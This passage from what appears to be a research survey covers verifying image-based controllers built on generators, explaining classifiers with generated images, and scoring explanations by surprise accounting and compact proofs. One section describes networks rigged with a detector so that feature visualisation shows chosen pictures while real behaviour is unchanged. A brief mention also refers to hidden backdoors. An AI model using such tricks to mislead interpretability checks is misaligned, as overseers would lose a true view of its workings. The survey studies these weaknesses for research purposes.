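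A good estimate of a model's failure probability could also help prevent failures. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, training can adjust the weights to lower it. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause failures and trains the model on them. Training with an estimation method that doesn't need such inputs could reduce the probability of failures that nobody has found.

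### Proving that no generated input causes a failure

Verification checks whether a failure is possible at all. A verifier analyses a whole set of noise vectors at once, such as every z whose numbers lie between −1 and 1, rather than running the composed network on one vector at a time. For each layer, it calculates limits that are guaranteed to contain every value the layer can take for z in that set. If the limits on the output exclude a failure, no z in the set can cause one.

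The simplest limits are intervals. If the input of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between 0 and 3. But a separate interval for each value ignores how the values depend on each other. Suppose a generator produces two pixels, x1 = z and x2 = −z, with z between −1 and 1, and a classifier adds them. The sum is always 0, but each pixel lies between −1 and 1, so adding their intervals gives a range from −2 to 2.

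Better verifiers express their limits as linear functions of z. In this example the two terms cancel and the range shrinks to exactly 0. A ReLU isn't linear, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. For an input x between −1 and 3, the output is at least 0 and at most 0.75(x + 1). Each such step loosens the limits. If the final limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier divides the set of z into smaller pieces and checks each one, returning a proof, a counterexample or no decision.

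A proof also limits the probability of failure. If z consists of ten independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability that any of them falls outside the range −5 to 5 is about 6 × 10^-6. A proof that no failures occur when all ten are within this range therefore limits the failure rate on generated inputs to about 6 × 10^-6, even if every z outside the range leads to a failure.

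In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) verified the behaviour of a face generator followed by a classifier. They took the latent codes (the generator's inputs) of two images and considered every code on the straight line between them. Moving along this line can turn a head from one side to the other, and their system checks, for example, that a baldness classifier gives the same answer throughout.

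A ReLU network bends such a line into a chain of shorter straight segments, and the chain can become very long. Their system, ApproxLine, covers some of the segments with boxes instead of tracking them individually. It can also guarantee limits on the probability of an answer along the line. They report that it scaled to networks of nearly 100,000 neurons, much larger than exact methods could handle. But a line covers very little of a latent space with many dimensions, so a proof for one head turning doesn't apply to other faces.

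### An aircraft guided by a camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) covered a full range of situations by choosing a very small problem. An aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error from each image, and a simple formula turns the two numbers into a steering angle. The images are greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels.

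The researchers trained a GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two noise numbers for everything else that varies, such as which part of a dashed line is in view. The verifier couldn't handle this GAN, so they trained a simpler network to imitate it, with four hidden layers of 256 units and about 232,000 weights. They joined it to the controller and verified the combination in four steps:

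1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle that any state in the cell and any permitted noise could produce.
3. Work out which cells the aircraft could be in one time step later.
4. Follow these links from cell to cell to find every starting point from which the aircraft might leave the runway.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever on it it starts, if its heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft pointed outwards. They also showed that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. They don't report how long the computation took.

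The proof leaves out some of the generator's images. Images made from noise near the edge of the permitted range often contained artefacts, so the researchers narrowed the range for both noise numbers from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, which keeps 64% of the original noise. By their own measure, the restricted generator matched the training images about as well as before.

### Larger images and longer computations

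Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found two reasons this approach overestimates the set of reachable states. First, the range of steering angles for a cell ignores which angle goes with which state, the same loss of dependence as in the two-pixel example. Second, after every time step, the method counts a whole cell as reachable if the aircraft could be in any part of it, and these errors accumulate. In one illustration, the method marks nine cells as reachable after two steps, although the true set is smaller than three cells.

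To solve this, they enlarged the composed network by adding the equations of motion to the generator and controller, then joining several time steps into one network, so that the verifier could track the dependence throughout. On the taxiing problem, the set of states that could not be ruled out in the long run was 175% larger with the older method than with theirs.

They also introduced a harder problem, in which a car has to brake before it reaches an obstacle. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, in greyscale or colour, and the colour ones have 24 times as many values as the runway images. The older method couldn't prove that any starting state was safe.

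In September 2026 this problem was still only partly solved. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) first use simulation to search for failures in each of 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds, then apply several kinds of verification to the remaining cells. One kind of verification works backwards from a collision to the states that could lead to it. The table shows the results.

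| Images and verifier | Weights in the generator | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 430,000 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 29,000 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The cells that the earlier work had left undecided took almost all the computing time. Akinwande and colleagues needed less than 10 hours on an Nvidia H100 for the 2,669 cells already proved safe, or about 13 seconds each, but about 1,030 hours for the undecided cells, or 16 minutes each. In the colour version, they had analysed only three of the 1,825 undecided cells, and they expect the whole problem to take about 3,600 hours.

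The colour results also rely on a different generator. The original GAN has 3.86 million weights, and its verification problem didn't fit in an H100's memory. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a network of 29,000 weights that matched unseen simulator images more closely. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as the lighting, rather than arbitrary noise, so each proof covers a stated range of physical conditions.

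The verifier lets these conditions change at every step, 20 times a second. This makes a proof stronger than it needs to be, but it also means some of the failures could depend on lighting that flickers in a way no real scene would.

The network that processes the colour images had to change too. The original uses attention, the central operation in a transformer, which is hard to bound tightly. In a comparison with 10 hours of computation each, the verifier proved 120 cells safe for a convolutional network with 98,000 weights and only 10 for an attention network of the original size, 1.73 million weights. The attention network was more than twice as accurate at judging distance, so the network that was easier to verify was the worse controller. Both networks are tiny compared with an ordinary image classifier such as ResNet-50.

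### Rare inputs that the generator never learned

Every result in this section that uses a generator applies to generated inputs. Cai and colleagues explain that one would like to prove a statement about all images of a car five metres ahead, but can prove it only for the images that a particular GAN produces of such a car. They add that safety on the GAN's images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on simulated images and likewise have no formal guarantee connecting it to a real camera.

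Gaps in a generator's training data matter more for rare failures than for averages. If a certain kind of scene appears in one image out of 100,000, a training set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it, which leaves the generator nothing to learn from. The images for the taxiing problem came from a single 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. So neither a proof that covers every possible z nor an estimated failure rate of 10^-9 on generated inputs applies to a wet runway at night.

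Katz and colleagues tried to measure what their generator misses by using the verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce. This showed that an alternative generator drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. They also suggest verifying the controller on generated images with added noise, so that a proof would cover real images that are close but not identical to generated ones.

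We would still have to show that real images are that close, and the only way to check is to sample them. If 10,000 new photographs all lay within the required distance, we could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of photographs lie outside it. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about three billion photographs.

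## Explaining a classifier with generated examples

Suppose a classifier fails on one photograph in 10,000. To fix this, an engineer needs to see what those photographs have in common, which the failure rate doesn't show. Several methods therefore use a generator to make pictures for a person to look at. The generator keeps the pictures realistic, and its importance is clearest in comparison with older methods that don't use one.

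### Covering part of a photograph

A heat map marks the regions of a photograph that affect the classifier's answer. To score a region, a program covers it, usually with grey pixels, random noise or a blurred copy of what was there, and runs the classifier again. The score is the drop in the probability s of the original label, s(x) − s(x'), where x is the original photograph and x' is the covered one.

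Photographs with grey squares almost never occur in the input distribution D. The score therefore mixes the effect of hiding the covered content with the effect of the grey square itself, which the classifier was not trained to handle, so the heat map partly describes how the classifier behaves on inputs it will almost never receive.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) shows how large the second effect can be. A ResNet-50 classifier gave one photograph a 0.832 probability of showing a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, while greying out pieces of the background, with the car still there, lowered it to 0.003. From these numbers, the background seems to matter more than the car.

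The grey pieces can also lead the classifier to choose particular labels. LIME, a popular heat-map method, divides a photograph into about 50 pieces and greys out random sets of them. Agarwal and Nguyen made 100,000 such images from 200 photographs. The classifier labelled about 20.5% of them "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). If it had used its 1,000 labels equally often, these three would have accounted for 0.3%.

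Blurring has the opposite fault of removing too little. When the researchers blurred 2,000 photographs completely, the average probability of the original label was still 0.32. They also replaced the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and counted how many a second classifier, Inception-v3, still labelled correctly.

| What replaces the bird | Still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
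| A blurred copy | 26.4% |
| Grey pixels | 13.3% |
| Plausible background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The plausible background came from an inpainter, a network trained to fill gaps in pictures. It takes a photograph and a region and returns a completed photograph. The program then calculates s(x) − s(x') as before. For the freight car, filling in the background pieces instead of greying them out gave a probability of 0.898, and replacing the whole car with background gave 0.001.

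Agarwal and Nguyen added the inpainter to three heat-map methods and checked how well the maps located the main object. The error fell modestly, from 41.9% to 38.95% for a sliding square, from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME, and from 24.4% to 24.03% for a method that gradually enlarges the covered region. The new maps also did better on a test that deletes the highest-rated pixels and measures how quickly the probability falls. But that test sets the deleted pixels to zero, so it has the flaw the inpainter was meant to remove.

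In-filling also changes the meaning of the score. When the square covered only part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car and the probability was 0.840, slightly above the original. The map therefore shows that part of the car as unimportant, although the classifier may well use it. The score measures the information a region adds beyond what the inpainter can predict from its surroundings, so a better inpainter can produce a different map of the same classifier. Inpainters also make mistakes. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter added feathers and beaks to the scenery when it filled in the background around a bird.

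### Searching for an image that excites a unit

While a heat map explains a network's output for a single photograph, activation maximisation explains one unit of the network, such as the score for "candle" or a number in an inner layer. It searches for an image that makes the unit's value as large as possible. If the search can change every pixel freely, it tends to find fooling images, which no person would recognise. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) restricted the search to images that a generator can produce.

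The input is a unit h of the network and a trained generator g, which turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into an image. The method looks for the code that maximises

Φ_h(g(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where Φ_h is the value of the unit, ‖y‖ is the size of the code, and λ is 0.005. It draws the image for the current code, runs the network on it, follows the gradient back through both networks to the code, adjusts the code and repeats. It also keeps each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. The output is a picture, often a convincing one, of a candle or a table lamp.

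Nguyen and colleagues argue that an optimised image can show whether a unit responds to an object's usual surroundings, which a real photograph can't. Lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so a photograph that excites the "lawn mower" unit doesn't show whether the grass contributes. The optimised image for that unit contained grass, which they took as evidence that the unit responds to it.

The method can also give researchers ideas for experiments. When researchers applied it to a network that recognises human activities in video, the frames of the generated videos didn't follow one another smoothly. They then shuffled the frames of a real video and found that the network's decision hardly changed, so the network made little use of the order of events.

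The search finds an extreme case, though, which may look quite unlike the images that usually activate the unit. The researchers also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognisable it was.

### Sampling images at a chosen confidence

An engineer may care more about ordinary-looking images on which the classifier is confidently wrong. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes-TrEx*, sample such images instead of searching for the most extreme one. Their method takes a classifier, a generator and a target confidence t. If f(g(z)) is the classifier's confidence in the chosen class, it draws the noise z with a probability proportional to

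p(z) × exp(−(f(g(z)) − t)²/(2σ²)).

The factor p(z) favours noise that the generator would ordinarily receive, which produces typical images. The other factor favours images with a confidence close to t. With σ at 0.05, as in the paper, a confidence 0.05 away from t multiplies the probability by 0.61, and one 0.2 away multiplies it by about 1/3,000. The method samples with a random walk through z, much as Wu and Hilton did for rare outputs of language models, and returns a collection of images.

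The best example uses CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres. The "generator" is the drawing program, and z is the list of objects with their positions, colours and materials. Booth and colleagues found a scene that had only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained one sphere. A heat map highlighted a small red cylinder. When they removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%. Because the program can redraw a scene without an object, this test doesn't require covering the object with a grey patch or using an inpainter to fill the gap.

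In another scene, the classifier was 93.5% confident that there was one cube, although there were none. Removing a shiny red cylinder lowered its confidence only to 29.0%, so something else in the scene also contributed to the error.

A test set may contain too few of these failures to be a good place to look for them. Among 15,000 CLEVR test images, the researchers found between 0 and 15 confident mistakes for each kind of answer they checked. None were scenes wrongly classified as containing two cylinders, but *Bayes-TrEx* produced several of those. In the MNIST test set, the classifier confidently disagreed with the labels of 84 of 10,000 digits, but on inspection the label was wrong in 60 of these cases and the classifier in only 24.

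The samples don't show how common the failures are. The formula fixes only the relative probabilities of different images, so the method would return a full set of images even for a failure that affects one input in a billion. The random walk also works only when z contains few numbers.

Comparisons based on a few samples also need care. One classifier adapted to MNIST was more accurate than its unadapted version on the test set (71% against 61%), but less accurate on generated digits that each classified with high confidence (72% against 80%). Booth and colleagues conclude that the adapted classifier is overconfident. However, they labelled only 100 digits for each classifier, so the eight-point difference could easily be due to chance.

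### Learning factors that change the answer

A single number in a generator's noise often affects several features at once, such as the shape and the thickness of a digit. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, train a generator that separates the features the classifier uses from those it ignores. Its noise has two parts, α and β, and only α is supposed to affect the classifier's answer Y. Training chooses the generator g that maximises

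I(α; Y) + λ × Sim(D_g, D).

Sim measures how closely the generated images match the data, and λ sets its weight. I(α; Y) is the mutual information between α and Y, which is how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose α has two equally likely values, and the classifier labels 90% of images with one value "8" and 10% of images with the other. The mutual information is then 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if α determined the label and 0 if α made no difference. Mutual information usually measures only association, but here it also measures the causal effect of α on Y, because α and β are independent and nothing else influences α.

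O'Shaughnessy and colleagues decide how many factors to use in three steps:

1. Use only β, and add factors until the images stop getting closer to the data.
2. Move factors from β to α one at a time, raising λ so that the images stay realistic.
3. Stop when another factor in α no longer increases the mutual information.

For a network that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, the method gave one factor in α and seven in β. The output is a row of images in which one factor changes and the others stay fixed. Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish a 3 from an 8, while the β factors changed features such as slant and thickness. A heat map can't separate the loops from the slant, because the same pixels show both.

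The same classifier can receive different explanations depending on λ. One test classifier, like the AND gate, outputs 1 only when two separate conditions hold. With a small λ, each factor in α changed both conditions together. With a larger λ, the factors came closer to controlling a separate condition each. A small λ may also let the generator produce unrealistic patterns that sway the classifier, because the generator's training rewards any influence on Y.

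### Asking why the answer wasn't something else

A counterfactual image is a version of a photograph, changed as little as possible, that would get a different label. It answers questions such as "why is this a 4 and not a 9?" Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, first find noise z0 for which g(z0) closely resembles the input image. They then find the nearest z, by the squared distance ‖z − z0‖², that meets two conditions:

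- The classifier considers the original label and the alternative equally likely.
- Every other label is less likely than both.

The output is the difference between the two images. For the 4, it shows that closing the gap at the top would make the digit a 9. Without the condition about other labels, an earlier method often drifted towards a third digit, so its picture explained the wrong contrast.

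Feghahati and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men, with 95% accuracy. When they asked why the network classified a woman as dark-haired and not blonde, the counterfactual changed mostly her eyes. Lightening the eyes in a photograph then raised the probability of "blonde". They conclude that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour. But the probabilities in their graphs change by only a few percentage points, so eye colour seems to be one influence among several.

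Many newer methods make counterfactuals with diffusion models. They add some noise to the photograph, then remove it step by step while nudging the image towards the new label. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on noisy images, so the nudge is often based on the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean picture. The amount of noise controls how much can change, from new textures with a little noise to new objects with a lot. These methods suit detailed photographs much better than the small generators in *CDeepEx*, and they don't require a search for a z0 that reproduces the photograph.

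Diffusion models can also make changes unrelated to the classifier, however. If blonde hair and pale eyebrows usually occur together in the training photographs, the diffusion model may lighten both, even if the classifier looks only at the hair. Editing each feature separately can show which one affects the classifier. Another check is to add and remove the same amount of noise without nudging. If that alone lowers the probability of the original label from 0.95 to 0.70, and the full method lowers it to 0.40, the nudging accounts for only 0.30 of the 0.55 fall. Counting changed labels isn't a sufficient test, because an adversarial pattern too faint to see can change a label without explaining anything.

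### Real photographs as a rival explanation

The simplest alternative to a generated picture is a real photograph that strongly activates the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested which helps people more. Each participant saw reference images for one feature of Inception V1, an image classifier. Some activated the feature very strongly and others very weakly. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

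The ten participants were right 82% of the time (±4 points, or two standard errors) with optimised synthetic references and 92% of the time (±2 points) with real photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants found a larger gap, 91% with photographs against 72% with synthetic images. Experts did no better than other people. Participants also did better with real photographs when they saw only one reference image, though both scores were lower.

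Real references arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on real images. That is a good reply if the goal is prediction, but it doesn't settle whether the lawn mower unit responds to the grass. The test photographs were also extreme cases, chosen to make the task as easy as possible.

The study made its synthetic images by optimising pixels under hand-written rules for making pictures look natural, so it doesn't directly test images from a trained generator. It still sets a standard for them, which is that anyone who offers generated examples as explanations should show that they help people predict what the classifier will do better than photographs from the dataset do.

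### Pictures that can show anything

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that activation maximisation produced whatever picture they chose, while the networks' behaviour on real photographs stayed almost the same.

In one example, a unit responds to feathers in real photographs, but the search for its ideal image produces a donut. The researchers added a small detector whose output n is 1 for a real photograph and 0 for an image from the search. The deceptive unit then calculates

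ReLU(donut − kn) + ReLU(feather − k(1 − n)),

where "donut" and "feather" are the values of two existing units and k is a very large number. For a real photograph, the first term is 0 and the second equals the feather unit. For an image from the search, only the donut unit counts.

They did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The detector was right 99.49% of the time, and its mistakes caused the loss of accuracy. With a further change, the units could display the Mona Lisa.

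Another version needs no detector, because the search usually drives units to much higher values than any photograph does. The researchers added units that switch on only at those higher values. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then gave nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Few networks are built to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary ones. If an optimised picture of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They found that the optimised pictures activated largely different units. They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images, although they still consider it useful for studying a network's internal features. They also prove that the method can't be guaranteed to be reliable unless one already knows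 a lot about the network.

These experiments used pixel-level searches. More realistic pictures from a generator would probably not prevent the deception, because the deception requires only a detector that can tell the pictures from real photographs, like the one Odunlami and colleagues trained.

### Mistaking the generator's habits for the classifier's

Even without deception, features of a picture may come from the generator rather than the classifier. A generator trained on thousands of images of lawn mowers on grass may add grass to every lawn mower, even if the classifier does not use the grass. The main test is to keep the generator fixed and change the classifier. Features that come from the classifier should change too.

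Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half containing ordinary photographs and half containing altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for one network, recoloured for another and blurred for the third. The same generator produced ordinary objects for the ordinary classes and objects with the matching alteration for the altered classes, so its bias towards realistic pictures didn't determine the result.

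Feghahati and colleagues trained a digit classifier without any 8s, then gradually added them until its accuracy on 8s reached 99%. At each stage they asked why another digit wasn't an 8. The explanations looked more and more like real 8s as the accuracy rose, although the generator never changed. They also trained their face generator on different photographs, in which an oval frame surrounds every face. The explanations for hair colour were similar to the earlier ones, but they showed a faint oval that came from the generator alone.

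Researchers can also plant a feature in the classifier so that they know the right explanation in advance. Feghahati and colleagues put a small grey square in the corner of every 8 in the training data. The resulting network recognised only 5% of normal 8s, and it labelled 77% of other digits "8" once they had the square. *CDeepEx*'s explanations of why a digit wasn't an 8 showed the square, while three heat-map methods didn't clearly show it.

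When a method finds no examples, it can be unclear whether the generator or the classifier is responsible. Booth and colleagues looked for digits that the classifier rated equally likely to belong to either of two classes. With a VAE as the generator, they found examples for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits, but with a GAN, which draws sharper images, they rarely succeeded. To test whether the random walk was failing, they trained a second classifier to give ambiguous predictions. The same GAN then produced examples for all ten pairs they tried, so the random walk was working and the original classifier seldom gave ambiguous predictions for sharp digits. Many of the VAE's examples were probably ambiguous because VAEs draw blurred images. In the MNIST test set, the classifier's predictions were similarly ambiguous for only 12 of 10,000 digits.

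None of these tests can reveal a feature that the generator cannot vary. Suppose a classifier relies on fine texture and the generator draws only smooth surfaces. *CDeepEx* measures the difference between the photograph and the generator's copy of it, and adds that difference back to every image it tries. This restores the texture but makes it the same in every image. The method would have to change the label by altering shapes, and someone viewing the result would conclude that the classifier relies on shape.

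## Measuring how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for

Researchers need a number to compare explanations, because a convincing picture of what a unit responds to doesn't show how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on that response. The matching sampling principle measures an explanation by how accurate an estimate it makes possible in a limited time. Surprise accounting adds up surprise in bits. With compact proofs, researchers compare the length of a proof with the accuracy it guarantees. Causal scrubbing measures how well a network still works after researchers swap the parts that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

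### Surprise accounting

ARC proposed surprise accounting in June 2024. The surprise of an event with probability p is log2(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten heads in a row are worth 10. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

An explanation can be scored by adding two terms, where a lower total is better. The first is the surprise of the explanation, which is the number of times it "just worked out" for no apparent reason or, equivalently, its number of free parameters. The second is how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who has the explanation.

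ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight input bits. The top and bottom halves each read all eight bits and contain seven AND or OR gates, and a final OR gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs 1 for all 256 inputs.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
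| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, so 256 ones in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. Knowing that the gate is an OR lowers the surprise to log2(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, per input, because an OR gate outputs 1 on three quarters of random inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND.

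The next pattern concerns 15 pairs of corresponding wires in the two halves. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Corresponding wires therefore tend to carry opposite values. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs and halves at each layer if the AND and OR gates are random, so it is −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability of a 1 from 0.75 to 0.78125. The pattern takes 15 bits to specify and saves only slightly more than that.

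It becomes useful with the last pattern, in which the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. The bottom half therefore always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always 1. Noticing this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates, and leaves nothing to explain.

ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, then copying and negating it. This fixed 23 two-way choices, matching the total surprise. According to ARC, when the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. It is much less clear how to count the optimisation that goes into training a network.

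The method also allows a lookup table to explain a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation has a lower total. An explanation based on how the network generalises might have a lower total, but the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" probably has to stay in the table.

### What surprise accounting leaves undefined

The 23 bits count the gates and the NOTs, but not the circuit's basic layout, the rules of logic or the computation needed to find the patterns. ARC compares the total with the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for statistical models. In bits, that criterion is the surprise of the examples under the fitted model plus ½ log2 n for each parameter, where n is the number of examples.

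The number of inputs to count is also unclear. A circuit with eight input bits has 256 possible inputs, but Gaussian noise can take infinitely many values, so someone has to choose a number, and the choice affects which explanation scores best. An explanation that takes 1,000 bits and saves 0.01 bits per input reduces the total only for more than 100,000 inputs. Surprise also cannot be calculated for estimators that return only a single number, such as an accuracy of 93%, because they give no probabilities for the other possible values.

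Structured inputs make the counting harder. If people only ever ran ARC's circuit on 16 of its 256 inputs, the behaviour would take only 16 bits to specify, and the complete explanation, at 23 bits, would score worse than no explanation. But specifying which 16 inputs occur would take about 83 more bits, or fewer if they follow a simple rule such as "the last four bits repeat the first four". ARC's example doesn't need these extra bits because every input occurs.

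ARC hoped to use the score to find explanations automatically. An algorithm would start with a general form of explanation, perhaps a generative model of the network's activations, and adjust its free parameters by gradient descent to reduce the total surprise. It would run alongside the network's training so that the explanation could take account of how training had optimised the network, including any hidden backdoors. The algorithm would need exact definitions of both terms.

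### Proof length and guaranteed accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used two measures instead of a single total. They trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The input distribution was uniform over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) sequences, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

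Each network has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47.

A proof in this study is a calculation on the network's weights, with a general argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. Wherever the calculation leaves out a detail of the network, it must use the worst possible value for that detail. The study includes 102 such calculations and measures their length in arithmetic operations.

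| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most about a million of these. Checking them is enough because the head's output is a weighted average, so if the network is right whenever the numbers besides the largest and the last are all the same, it is also right when they are mixed.

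The sub-cubic proofs also use how the attention works. They add up the worst cases for separate parts of the network. This can put the guaranteed accuracy far below the true accuracy, because the worst cases for two parts may require the same number in the sequence to have two different values at once. The refinement in the table reduces this problem and doubles the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

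Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions hold. Brute force needs 64 output scores for each of 2^24 sequences, or 2^30 parameters. The count falls to about 2^14 for the cubic proof and 2^13 for the sub-cubic one. These two proofs still gave weaker guarantees than brute force because they also discarded detail.

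Among proofs of similar length, those based on more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that the table of attention scores follows one simple pattern. On average, that pattern was about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, and networks with a higher ratio tended to have better guarantees.

The cubic method also works on longer sequences. When the task was to find the largest of 20 numbers, it guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Brute force would have taken about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as were used to train GPT-3.

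ARC sees proof length as the counterpart of the explanation's surprise, and the looseness of the guarantee as that of the surprise that remains given the explanation. Surprise accounting measures both kinds of surprise in bits, so they can be added. Proof length and looseness have no common unit for judging whether a proof 16 times shorter is worth a guarantee 25 percentage points lower.

### Noise that a proof can't dismiss

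The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The table of attention scores is the product of several weight matrices. Replacing the whole table with its main pattern causes only a small error, but calculating the table takes time. A shorter proof can simplify each matrix separately and then calculate an upper limit on the combined error. That limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

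If 1,000 errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01, they can add up to 10, but if their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.32 in size. A proof that bounds the total error has to allow for 10 unless it can show that the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they cancel, and suggest heuristic estimates of the typical case as one possible solution.

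### Proofs for other input distributions

Gross and colleagues explain that their method extends to non-uniform input distributions. The proof already divides the sequences into cases, so the only change needed is to weight each case by its probability under the input distribution. They warn that the guarantee may be poor if this distribution is far from uniform, because too little of the proof's computation may go to the most common inputs.

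Four thermometers in one room would be such a case, with readings that are usually close together. The sub-cubic proofs count the network as wrong whenever the largest number is too close to the second largest, so the accuracy they guarantee on these readings could be near zero even if the network were always right. A useful proof would have to focus on near ties. For photographs, it is difficult even to weight the cases, because nobody knows their probabilities under D.

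*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism. A verifier program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy over a given input distribution D. The explanation scores well if the bound is high and the proof is short, meaning that the verifier runs quickly. But D is fixed beforehand, so describing it doesn't count towards the proof's length.

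Researchers have also extended the method to networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues (not the Wu behind deduction-projection estimators) showed in 2025 that a more detailed explanation of these networks gave a better guarantee for the same proof length.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activations in many layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper shows how to turn this description into a proof that a language model has a low loss on its training dataset. The proof's inputs are therefore real text, treated as a list of examples.

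The proof starts with the gap between the real activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. It then limits how far this gap can grow:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from that layer,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 3, an error could grow 729-fold over six layers. For a whole model, the guarantees are still worthless, although within a single MLP layer they are not.

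Part of the new error comes from features that interact at the same neuron. In ordinary crosscoders for a small language model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for 30% of the total on average. Training with a penalty on interactions raised this to 80% and increased reconstruction error by only about 20%. In the model's middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with a mild penalty and 10% with none. Reducing these interactions should make future proofs shorter, but it doesn't yet provide a guarantee for a language model.

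### Swapping activations between inputs

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses an experiment rather than a proof. The method starts from an explanation drawn as a diagram, which matches parts of the network to the steps of a simpler calculation.

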